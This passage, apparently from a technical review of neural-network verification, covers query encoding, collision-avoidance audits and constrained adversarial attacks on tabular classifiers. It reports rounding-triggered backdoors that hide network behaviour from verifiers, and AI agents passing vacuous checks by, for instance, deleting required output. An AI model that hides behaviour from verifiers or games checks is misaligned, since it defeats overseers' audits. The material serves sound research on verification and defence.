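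Böing and colleagues translate a network into a program in which each ReLU unit is an if-statement, so each on/off pattern becomes a path through the program. For a network with 19 units, listing all 524,288 paths before checking any of them was not feasible. Checking for contradictions after each layer worked best.

They then tested a property of a network with 38 units. Finding all the satisfiable paths took 15 hours, and checking the property on them took 5 minutes and 25 seconds. MathSAT, a general solver that received the whole problem at once, took 43 minutes, while another, Z3, took more than five days. Listing the paths first is therefore much slower than using MathSAT for a single property. But the list can be reused, and if further properties take about as long as this one, the total time falls below MathSAT's at the 24th property.

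### How Mosaic builds its queries

The Mosaic algorithm of Teuber and colleagues has to simplify the logic of a query as well as handle curved conditions such as d ≥ v²/16. A network verifier accepts one region of inputs and a list of forbidden output regions, but queries from physics join many conditions with "and", "or" and "if". An engineer could split the query at every "or", but each split can double the number of queries, most of which Mosaic avoids.

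Mosaic starts by adding straight-line approximations of each curved condition to the query. For the braking car, a gap d of at least 39.1 metres guarantees that d ≥ v²/16 at speeds v up to 25 m/s, and a gap of at least 156.25 metres guarantees it at speeds up to 50 m/s. Mosaic also keeps the curved condition, so the meaning of the query does not change.

Two solvers then work together. One uses only logic, treating every condition as a statement that may be true or false, and finds a combination that satisfies the "ands" and "ors". The other checks whether any real numbers meet that combination. Logic alone would permit "the speed is above 25" together with "the speed is below 20", but arithmetic rules it out. Mosaic then looks for an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the conditions that is contradictory on its own, and rejects every other combination that contains it. If the core has two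 conditions, this removes a quarter of all true/false combinations.

When a combination of input conditions is possible, Mosaic makes it one tile of the input space and collects all the forbidden outputs for that tile into a single query. In an example from Teuber and colleagues, seven forbidden regions lie over three tiles, so the verifier runs three times instead of seven. The tiles never overlap, so the verifier does not analyse any input region twice.

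The verifier receives only the straight-sided version of each query, so it may report violations that the curved conditions would exclude. Each report covers a region with a single on/off pattern, so a solver can check the curved conditions there without handling the rest of the network. For the unsafe cruise-control network of the previous section, the solver dismissed 1,889 regions as false alarms. Without the straight-line approximations, it dismissed 5,658, and the run took 228 seconds instead of 87.

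The table shows how much the method reduces the number of queries. The two aircraft cases come from a collision-avoidance system and differ in the last advice the pilot received.

| Case | Combinations that logic permits | Combinations left after arithmetic | Queries sent to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
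| Aircraft, "descend at 2,500 ft/min or more" | 39.0 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

The largest case has 110 distinct conditions, which would allow about 10³³ combinations if they were independent. The figure of 39 trillion is an upper bound on what naive rewriting would generate, and an existing rewriting tool might produce fewer. Most of the reduction comes from discarding contradictions and merging combinations that differ only in a condition that doesn't affect the result. Grouping by tile then cuts the remainder by a factor of about 3.5. Mosaic called the arithmetic solver 78,500 times to achieve this reduction.

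### Reusing contradictions

Verifiers often run many similar queries on one network, and most tools start each query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record the on/off combinations that one query rules out and apply that record to later queries. They prove that this is safe if the new query is a *refinement* of the old one, meaning that its inputs and forbidden outputs both lie within those of the old query. A combination that no input in a region can produce is also impossible in any part of that region.

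One test measured how much a picture of a handwritten digit can change before a network might classify it differently. The tool tries different amounts of change, each defining a region of possible pictures, and it can reuse contradictions found in a larger region when it checks a smaller one. With this reuse, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the tool finished 185 of 1,000 pictures within the time limit instead of 160. Another test used 491 queries about a spacecraft-docking controller. The tool cut difficult regions into pieces and reused each region's recorded contradictions when checking its pieces, and the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

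The gain was much smaller when the researchers looked for the pixels that determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 pictures produced contradictions that the tool could reuse, and the average explanation for those 70 shrank from 848.5 pixels to 844.2.

Under the refinement rule, an overseer who narrows an invariant can keep every recorded contradiction. If she widens it to include a missed region, the new query is no longer a refinement of the old one, and a combination that was impossible inside the old invariant may be possible in the added region. Reusing the old record could then exclude reachable behaviour from the repaired audit.

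### Impossible, or proved safe?

A verifier may discard a region because no input encountered in use falls there, or because it has proved that the network behaves acceptably there. The proof holds whether or not inputs from that region occur in use.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, speed up verification purely by discarding inputs already proved safe. Their method computes a set containing every output that a region of inputs could produce. It then works backwards to find which of those inputs might lead to a forbidden output, and continues with only those. In their worked example, a small network has two inputs that range over a square, and its first output must stay below 1.5. The backward step leaves only one-eighth of the square to check.

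The method reduced the average number of subproblems by 59.6 per cent on a standard set of aircraft benchmarks and by 65.3 per cent on a sentence-classification set. Each round took longer, but the longest run on the aircraft set fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. These savings do not depend on an engineer's beliefs about the world being correct.

A solver can exclude a pattern as impossible for different reasons. In the two-unit network, the weights make it impossible for any input to switch both units on. Suppose an engineer adds the invariant x ≥ 1. The solver now also discards the patterns in which the first unit is off. If a faulty sensor delivers x = −3, one of those patterns occurs, and nobody has checked what the network does next. The solver treats both exclusions alike, although only the second depends on the sensor.

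In the record that Elsaleh and colleagues keep, a verifier stores a combination whenever no input that produces it can lead to a forbidden output. The record therefore mixes combinations that never occur with combinations that occur but are harmless.

An engineer can check whether an exclusion depends on the invariant by removing the invariant from the query and running the solver again. If the query is still unsatisfiable, the network behaves acceptably whether or not the invariant is true. An unsatisfiable core can give the same information with less work. If the core contains no condition from the invariant, the contradiction does not depend on the invariant.

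### A common language for queries

Engineers usually write these queries in VNN-LIB, a shared format that lets them run the same query on different tools. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes serious faults in the format's first version. Nobody had formally defined its grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. Nobody had defined exactly which mathematical problem a query stood for either, so it was impossible to prove that a tool answered it correctly. A query could also mention only one network, with one input and one output.

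Version 2.0 gives queries a grammar and an exact meaning. A query is satisfiable if some assignment of inputs makes all its assertions true. Roy and colleagues checked the standard's consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. A query can now cover several networks, or two copies of one network, and can set conditions on values inside a network. It must declare the type of number each input and output uses.

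An engineer uses the same "assert" command to write the invariant, any other conditions on the input and the forbidden output, so the language does not mark which conditions are claims about the world.

### When the assumptions contradict each other

An unsatisfiable result can come from a mistake in the assumptions. Suppose an engineer wants to check the braking car when it is fast and close, so she adds the conditions v ≥ 20 and d ≤ 20 to the invariant d ≥ v²/16. At 20 m/s the invariant requires a gap of at least 25 metres, so no state meets all three conditions. The solver then returns "unsatisfiable" whether she asks if the network always brakes fully or if it never brakes.

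Logicians say that such a claim holds *vacuously*. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking chip designs, gives the example of a rule that every request must eventually be granted. A system satisfies this rule if nobody ever sends it a request. The audit claim "if I(x), then Q(f(x))" is meant to hold vacuously for each input outside the invariant, but it is a fault if the claim holds vacuously because no input lies inside the invariant.

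An engineer can check whether the assumptions contradict each other by removing the network and the forbidden output from the query and asking the solver for one input that satisfies the assumptions. The result should now be "satisfiable". The engineer should also inspect the returned input, because a strange one may reveal a wrong unit or a reversed inequality. One example proves only that the assumptions are consistent, and they may still exclude most of the reachable set.

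*LASA* also cites a more general test for finding parts of a rule that have no effect. An engineer replaces a part with "true", then with "false", and compares the results. If "granted" becomes "false", the rule requires every request to be followed by something that never happens, so only a system without requests can pass. Replacing Q with "false" in the audit claim gives the check for contradictory assumptions.

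Vacuous checks also get past human reviewers. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined programs in which an AI agent repeats a task until an automatic check accepts the result. They found 47 vacuous checks in 57 such programs from their own catalogue, all in code that had shipped and passed review. An agent could pass such a check by deleting the file it was supposed to produce.

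One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from the same list of references it used to judge them. A made-up case from a law report not on the list did not match the pattern, so the check never examined it and passed the document. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend that a check first require the thing it checks to exist. That would catch the deleted file, but catching an invented citation in a document that also has a genuine one would take a search that does not depend on the list.

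### When the hardware rounds differently

Most verifiers prove results about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The order in which a computer adds numbers can therefore change the total. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. Graphics processors divide long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the numbers can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs processed together.

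Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested whether a network could exploit this difference to hide harmful behaviour from a verifier. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added small detector units whose output depends on how the computer does the sum. The most difficult detector adds 512 ones to a very large number and then subtracts that number. With exact arithmetic, the result is 512. But if the computer starts with the large number, rounding removes each added one and the result is 0, which switches on a backdoor that changes the network's classifications.

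A verifier that calculates the sum as 512 treats the branch with the backdoor as impossible and discards everything beneath it, although the hardware can still reach that branch. The inspection therefore misses that region, even though nobody made a mistake about the physical world.

Szász and colleagues built five such networks. Two react to the number of digits the computer stores, and three to the order of addition. The networks classified 98.11 per cent of test pictures correctly when the backdoor was off and 0.11 per cent when it was on. The researchers ran the order-sensitive networks in eight settings, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and either one or ten pictures at a time. The easiest backdoor to trigger came on in five of them. With one library on a graphics processor, changing from ten pictures at a time to one was enough to trigger it.

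They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 pictures each. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the pictures.

| Backdoor | Settings in which it came on | Configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of digits stored | One of two formats, by design | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
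| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Every configuration therefore failed at least two of the tests. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck, since those verifiers happen to use wider bounds or a different order. Several of the tools allow for rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact result, and the deployed computer may produce a number outside those bounds.

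The experiment used sabotaged networks, and the hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight settings. The experiment proves that an attacker could hide behaviour in this way, but it does not measure how often ordinary networks fail after verification. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports, citing earlier studies, that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of verifiers' proofs.

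The remedy is to verify the calculation that the deployed machine performs. Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds are reliable if the machine always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding, but they do not offer a verifier that does this for real networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes another approach, in which engineers write the network as a program, usually in C, and verify that program. ONNX, the usual file format for networks, lacks the detail needed for this.

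*TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking the results of neural networks on different hardware, notes that systems can remove the variation in results by fixing the order of operations, but this slows them considerably and takes a lot of engineering work. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query states whether its numbers are in a computer format, such as 32-bit, or of type "real". An author who chooses "real" lets the tool use exact arithmetic and accepts that the proof may not hold on the deployed machine.

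## What did these methods find in aircraft collision avoidance?

A collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, advises the pilot how to prevent it. Large airliners must carry an older system called TCAS. Its successor, ACAS X, uses tables of precalculated scores for each manoeuvre in each situation. In ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the table for turns exceeds 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes, according to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for such networks.

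The 45 networks became one of the most popular test cases in verification, but they come from an early prototype. The version of ACAS X that regulators accepted still looks up its advice in tables, according to the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025).

Each network has 300 ReLU units and receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks runs.

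In studies of these networks, a collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The official term is a near mid-air collision, and Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten are actual collisions.

### Checks of single responses

*Reluplex* tested ten properties, each about a network's response to a single input. All 42 networks tested satisfied the property that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. However, 35 networks violated the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

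Researchers still use these properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 45 networks remain a benchmark, with 186 queries and about two minutes for each. Other recent work on the networks also examines single responses. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) estimates how likely a network is to violate one property, and *Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules connecting the values inside a network to its advisories.

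A system can pass all such checks and still steer an aircraft into a collision. The property about an intruder directly ahead requires a turn, but the turn may be too weak, or the next advisory may reverse it. The property also does not cover intruders approaching from behind.

A closed-loop check can catch such failures, but it needs a model of flight, the rules for switching between 45 networks, and a very large set of starting positions. Bak and Tran (2022) report in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that earlier closed-loop studies of these networks covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting positions.

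### A search that starts from the collision

Bak and Tran searched backwards from every possible collision. To avoid running the networks in reverse, they modified the system to first round positions, speeds and headings to a grid. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, which can be found by running the network forward once for that cell.

The first attempt used cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Covering all collisions took 4 squares for position, 11 ranges for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for height (the same throughout, or converging). These multiply to 1,267,200 starting partitions.

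For each partition, the algorithm calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advisory the pilot was following. It then runs the networks on every grid cell in that set and keeps only the cells where they produce that advisory. The remaining states become the starting point for the next step back. If no states remain, nothing leads to that collision. If the search reaches a distance over 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, it has found a path from an ordinary starting position to a collision. The search greatly reduces the amount of inspection by never visiting states that cannot lead to a collision.

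Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, and a pilot who follows each advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions make any failure the search finds more convincing, because a noisy sensor or a slow pilot can't have caused it, but they make a proof of safety less convincing, because real encounters often violate them.

The search found collisions in the rounded system, usually in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the own aircraft flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way.

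In another case, the system caused the collision. The intruder was coming from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the own aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, was already moving out of its path. From Bak and Tran's starting positions, the two would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the system advised a right turn that brought them within 254 feet of each other.

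A third collision may have come from how the network receives angles. The intruder was directly behind, where its direction can be written as 180 or −180 degrees. As the number jumped from one to the other, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft collided a few seconds later.

Some of these encounters may be infeasible. Bak and Tran took their operating range from the networks' training data, which included speeds up to 1,200 feet per second (711 knots). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official standards for ACAS X go up to only 600 knots (1,013 feet per second). An overseer who applied that limit would dismiss the first two collisions because the intruder was too fast, but would keep the third, in which the intruder flew at 390 feet per second and the own aircraft at 111.

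### Would simulation have found the collisions?

Engineers had earlier tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that one cannot tell from such a figure whether the noise or the system itself causes the near collisions.

They ran their own simulations under the same ideal assumptions as their search, drawing starting states evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each of the two height cases.

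| Height of the two aircraft | Average collisions per batch | Highest own speed in a simulated collision (ft/s) | Highest own speed in a collision found by backward search (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same throughout | 17.07 | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Converging | 0.07 | 343.0 | 964.1 |

When the aircraft were at the same height, about one run in 88,000 ended in a collision, so a single batch would have exposed the problem. When their heights were converging, at least 93 of the 100 batches must have contained no collision. An engineer who ran only one of those batches would have seen 1.5 million runs without a collision, even though the system was unsafe.

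The simulations also missed the more extreme combinations of speed. The backward search found a collision in which an aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second. An overseer who used the collisions from 150 million simulated runs with converging heights to decide where the system is safe might wrongly conclude that an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second is safe.

The usual safety measure is the *risk ratio*, which divides the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system by the probability without it. Because this measure averages over encounters, a system can have a low risk ratio and still turn some harmless encounters into collisions, as in the case of the intruder from behind.

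### How much a speed restriction gained

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the own aircraft to high speeds.

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Collisions, usually found within a minute |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | Collision at an own speed of 964.1 |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Proof for the rounded system in about 32 minutes |
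| Exactly 200 | Exactly 185 | Proof for the rounded system in 60.6 seconds |

The proof for 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second used a finer grid and checked 3.7 million partitions. It covers 18 per cent of the original range of own speeds. However, the standards limit speed to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, so the finished system would never have to handle most of the speeds for which the restriction made a proof possible.

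The collision at 964.1 feet per second barely counted as one. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same height, 1.5 feet inside the limit, and the intruder was flying at 1,198 feet per second. The collision still shows that the system is not safe just below the proved range.

The last row of the table uses the same conditions as an earlier study by Julian and Kochenderfer, who proved a simplified successor of the networks safe at those two speeds. Their analysis took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's took at most about two, on larger networks, though it applies to rounded inputs. Both proofs are correct, but neither would have revealed the collisions at other speeds.

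The proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original one. A developer could make the proof apply by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, though this would probably make the advice slightly worse. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second cover 2,200 feet between checks, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the starting sets would extend the method to continuous time.

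### The vertical system

A related prototype, VCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues analysed it with VerSAILLE, using a control envelope and an invariant that earlier researchers had proved for vertical collision avoidance.

Teuber and colleagues assumed that the intruder stays in level flight. They covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second for the pilot's own aircraft, and times to collision between 6 and 40 seconds. "Strengthen" advisories require the pilot to accelerate harder than ordinary advisories do.

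| Previous advisory | Verdict | Counterexample regions | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
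| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent at the same rate, and six seconds later the aircraft have a near mid-air collision that better advice would have prevented.

The tool reports a separate region for each on/off pattern of the network's units, and regions can differ greatly in size, so the number of regions does not measure how dangerous a network is. The numbers are useful because the list is complete within the assumptions, so a developer knows every place where the network needs retraining or a backup. Finding the first counterexample took between 2 and 83 minutes, and most of the remaining time went into completing the list.

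The two "safe" verdicts have limits even in level flight. They exclude "clear of conflict" outputs, so a network could still fail to warn the pilot when it should. The results omit the ninth network, which is used when the previous output was "clear of conflict". Each verdict also covers only the advice of one network. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent, one of the six unsafe networks produces the next advice.

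Teuber and colleagues then dropped the level-flight assumption. A partial search found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well. After a "do not climb" advisory, for example, the network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, which led to a near mid-air collision. The researchers interpreted the advised rate in these examples as relative to the intruder's vertical speed. It could also mean the aircraft's absolute rate, and the examples do not show what would happen under that interpretation.

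### Correcting the networks against the table

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, instead compared the networks for VCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS, with the original tables at every grid point. They stored each disagreement in a smaller correction table. In use, the system checks the correction table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The networks alone matched the original tables at 99.65 per cent of points for HCAS and 97.77 per cent for VCAS, and the corrections raise both figures to 100 per cent.

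This removes every compression error at the grid points, but it guarantees only that the system agrees with the table, including where the table's advice leads to a collision. Between grid points, the corrected system uses the nearest one, while the original design blends the scores of several neighbouring points, so their advice may still differ.

The approach also relies on a narrow operating range. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards allow speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Each HCAS network has 53,792 grid points to check. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range would require about 1.2 billion points, roughly 22,000 times as many.

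### When an aircraft leaves the restricted range

An operator can monitor the own aircraft's speed and stop relying on Bak and Tran's proof when it drops below 1,000 feet per second, as it must before every landing. Bak and Tran also assume constant speed, so their proof doesn't cover an aircraft that slows from 1,150 to 1,050 feet per second during an encounter, even though it stays within the permitted range.

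The level-flight assumption is harder to enforce because it concerns someone else's aircraft, and it is likely to fail when the intruder has its own collision avoidance system. Katz and colleagues explain that two equipped aircraft coordinate, so that if one receives advice to climb, the other receives advice in the opposite direction. The intruder may then start to descend because the systems are working as intended. If intruders leave level flight in one encounter out of ten, the proof alone cannot show that the risk of collision is below 10 per cent per encounter.

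Pilots do not always follow a collision avoidance system's advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one obeyed air traffic control instead of a conflicting TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues say a contributing factor was that TCAS can perform badly when behaviour differs greatly from its built-in assumptions. TCAS allows the pilot five seconds to react, whereas Bak and Tran's proof allows no delay.

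An audit can miss recorded evidence that aircraft leave the declared range. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested a method for judging whether data represent an operating range. For the vertical system, they declared an intruder vertical speed of exactly zero, because only the own aircraft took avoiding action in their simulations. They also declared times to closest approach from 0 to 40 seconds, but the recorded times spanned 3.7 times that range, partly because recording continued after the aircraft had passed each other. Both measures still rated the match "excellent" because the assessment used only data inside the declared range. In the horizontal data, the intruder's speed spanned 4.7 times its declared range and received the same rating. Stefani and colleagues chose these ranges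 to demonstrate the method, not to certify an aircraft, but a real audit that reported only the rating would hide the same kind of discrepancy.

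## How far do real-world constraints shrink the attacks that a classifier must withstand?

A classifier that screens web links, network traffic or loan applications gets many of its inputs from people who want it to make a mistake, whereas a collision avoidance network gets its inputs from flight instruments. A fraudster can make small changes to a phishing link (one that leads to a fake site built to collect passwords) until the classifier lets it through. Researchers call such an altered input an *adversarial example*.

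Most early research on adversarial examples used pictures, in which an attacker can change every pixel independently. Security and financial data usually come as tables, in which each row describes one link, connection or loan, and each column, or *feature*, holds one fact about it. The features depend on one another, so an algorithm that changes them freely often produces a row that could never occur. An overseer may leave such rows out of a robustness test as infeasible if the rules she uses to recognise them are true.

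### Rules that valid data obey

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of constraint on an attack. The attacker cannot change some features, such as those the lender fills in on a loan application. Every feature must stay between a minimum and a maximum value. Every feature also has a type, so a count must be a whole number. Finally, some constraints relate features to each other; for example, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total.

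Network traffic has many relations between features. Of TCP and UDP, two common protocols for sending data over the internet, only TCP uses the control markers called TCP flags, so a UDP record with TCP flags is impossible. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, where the number of bytes in a record must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection.

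Such rules are domain constraints, and together they form an invariant I. An attack on a row x with correct label y is then a change δ that meets three conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, the size of δ is at most ε, and I(x + δ) holds.

The last condition removes attacks from the test, which is safe only if the invariant admits every row that an attacker could send. The relation between bytes and connections meets this standard, because software computes one feature from the other two. Other rules are weaker. For a set of loan records, *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) took each feature's limits from the most extreme values in the training data. Someone who earns more than every applicant in that data would exceed the income limit but could still apply for a loan.

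### Keeping a search within the rules

Attack algorithms use three main techniques to follow the rules. One is to give each rule a *penalty*, a number that is zero when a row satisfies the rule and grows the more the row violates it. For the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total), so a row with 12 open accounts but only 10 in total has a penalty of 2. The algorithm looks for changes that increase the classifier's error minus the sum of the penalties.

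*Projection* turns an invalid row into a valid one. If an attack has changed the number of connections, for instance, a repair step can recalculate the number of bytes. For more complicated rules, a solver can hold most features fixed and search for values of the others that satisfy every rule.

A *genetic search* mixes and mutates a population of candidate rows, keeping those that do best at fooling the classifier, staying close to the original and obeying the rules. It needs no access to the classifier's internals, but it is slow. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) therefore combines the techniques in an attack called CAA, which first runs CAPGD, a fast search with penalties and repairs, and then a genetic search.

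The strength of the attacker's search can matter more than the rules that inputs must obey. A phishing classifier called TabTransformer recognised 93.6 per cent of phishing links before any attack. Under the same rules, CAPGD reduced this to 10.9 per cent, while an older attack with penalties reduced it only to 91.9 per cent. The older result alone would suggest that the rules stopped almost all attacks. CAPGD adapts the size of its steps, repairs each candidate and makes a second attempt from a random starting point.

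CAPGD had no effect on any of five botnet classifiers. But when Simonetto and colleagues ran the full CAA attack on the same data for their benchmark, one of the five, TabNet, fell from 96 per cent accuracy to zero. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the constraints have removed every attack.

### Rules learned from past records

Experts may not know all the rules of a dataset, so Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned them from records. Their algorithm starts with every possible rule and deletes any that a record breaks. Suppose the records have two yes/no features, "uses TCP" and "has TCP flags". The algorithm starts with four rules, each forbidding one combination. If the records contain only TCP traffic with flags and other traffic without them, two rules remain, which forbid TCP traffic without flags and other traffic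 with them.

One surviving rule correctly forbids flags on traffic that doesn't use TCP. The other wrongly forbids TCP packets without flags, which attackers sometimes send to probe a network (a null scan). The algorithm keeps the wrong rule because nobody ran a null scan while the records were being collected.

Sheatsley and colleagues call a set of rules *sound* if every row that satisfies it is valid. This suits an attacker, who doesn't want to waste effort on impossible rows. An auditor instead needs every valid row to satisfy the rules. The researchers show that their algorithm cannot guarantee this unless the records already contain every valid row. To allow for the most dangerous attacker, they used the loosest rules their method can learn. Each rule lists one value for every feature, and a row must match at least one of those values. For one set of network records, 5,330 of roughly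 10,000 possible rules remained.

They then attacked their classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly adjusts all the features in the direction that most increases the error. Up to 82 per cent of the altered rows broke the learned rules. They used a solver to try to repair these rows by changing at most a fifth of their features. On a set of phishing pages, this restored 34 per cent of the classifier's accuracy, partly because many repaired rows no longer fooled it.

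That figure probably overstates how much the rules protect a classifier. The solver failed to repair about 40 per cent of the PGD rows for phishing pages, and the researchers counted all of these as correct classifications. They also designed an attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, nearly 60 per cent of PGD's rows broke the rules, but at most 10 per cent of the new attack's rows did, and the solver could repair almost all of those. An attacker who knows the rules in advance therefore loses far fewer rows to them than one who discovers them afterwards.

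The learned rules also excluded some genuine data. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training records alone, the rules rejected 1.7 per cent of the network records set aside for testing and 0.45 per cent of the phishing pages. An overseer who inspected only inputs that satisfy the rules would never see how the classifier treats the rejected data.

Some of the rules described the habits of past attackers. One rule linked certain connection errors to traffic spread over many destinations, a pattern that came almost entirely from network probes. The researchers also kept each altered attack within the range of values seen in earlier attacks of its kind, so that it would remain an attack. An attacker who sends packets more slowly than anyone in the records would fall outside that range.

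### An opposite result from the same group

A year earlier, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, concluded that constraints give a classifier no real protection. Their attack obeyed protocol rules and made malicious network records look harmless in more than 95 per cent of attempts. In one run, it changed an average of about four features per record.

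They also tested attackers who control only part of a record, freezing random selections of the 41 features and generating 17.7 million adversarial examples. The success rate began to fall sharply when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, but it was still slightly under 50 per cent with five.

The two studies used different rules, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The 2020 rules mainly linked other features to the protocol, and permitted any feature that had appeared with that protocol at least once. The attack could also change the protocol itself, and turning a UDP record into a TCP record raised the number of classifier inputs it could change from 27 to 112. The 2021 rules covered combinations of all the features, and the researchers had first cut the network records from 41 features to 11, so an attacker had fewer to change.

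Neither study replayed the altered traffic on a network. An attack meant to overload a server may no longer do so once an algorithm has changed its protocol and service. The results are also old, and one of the datasets derives from a collection published in 1999. The results remain useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on the choice of rules.

### Why attacks that ignore the rules mislead

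TabularBench, the 2024 benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, tests more than 200 classifiers on five datasets, which cover botnet traffic, loans, malware, phishing links and the survival of intensive-care patients. It reports *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs from the critical class, such as phishing links, that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The benchmark counts an attack as failed if it produces an input that violates the dataset's real-world constraints.

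The table gives the results for phishing links. The researchers trained these five classifiers in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples.

| Classifier | No attack (%) | Attack that ignores the rules (%) | Attack that obeys the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| TabTransformer | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| STG | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| TabNet | 93.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 |

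The constrained attack succeeds more often because it keeps searching for changes that both fool the classifier and obey the rules. The unconstrained attack stops at the first changes that fool the classifier, and many of these break the rules and so don't count, even though valid attacks also exist.

An engineer who relied on the unconstrained attack would choose RLN, which ranks first under that attack but fourth under the constrained one. The difference is even larger on the loan data, where the unconstrained attack did not lower the accuracy of any of the five classifiers, but the constrained attack cut RLN's from 68.3 per cent to zero.

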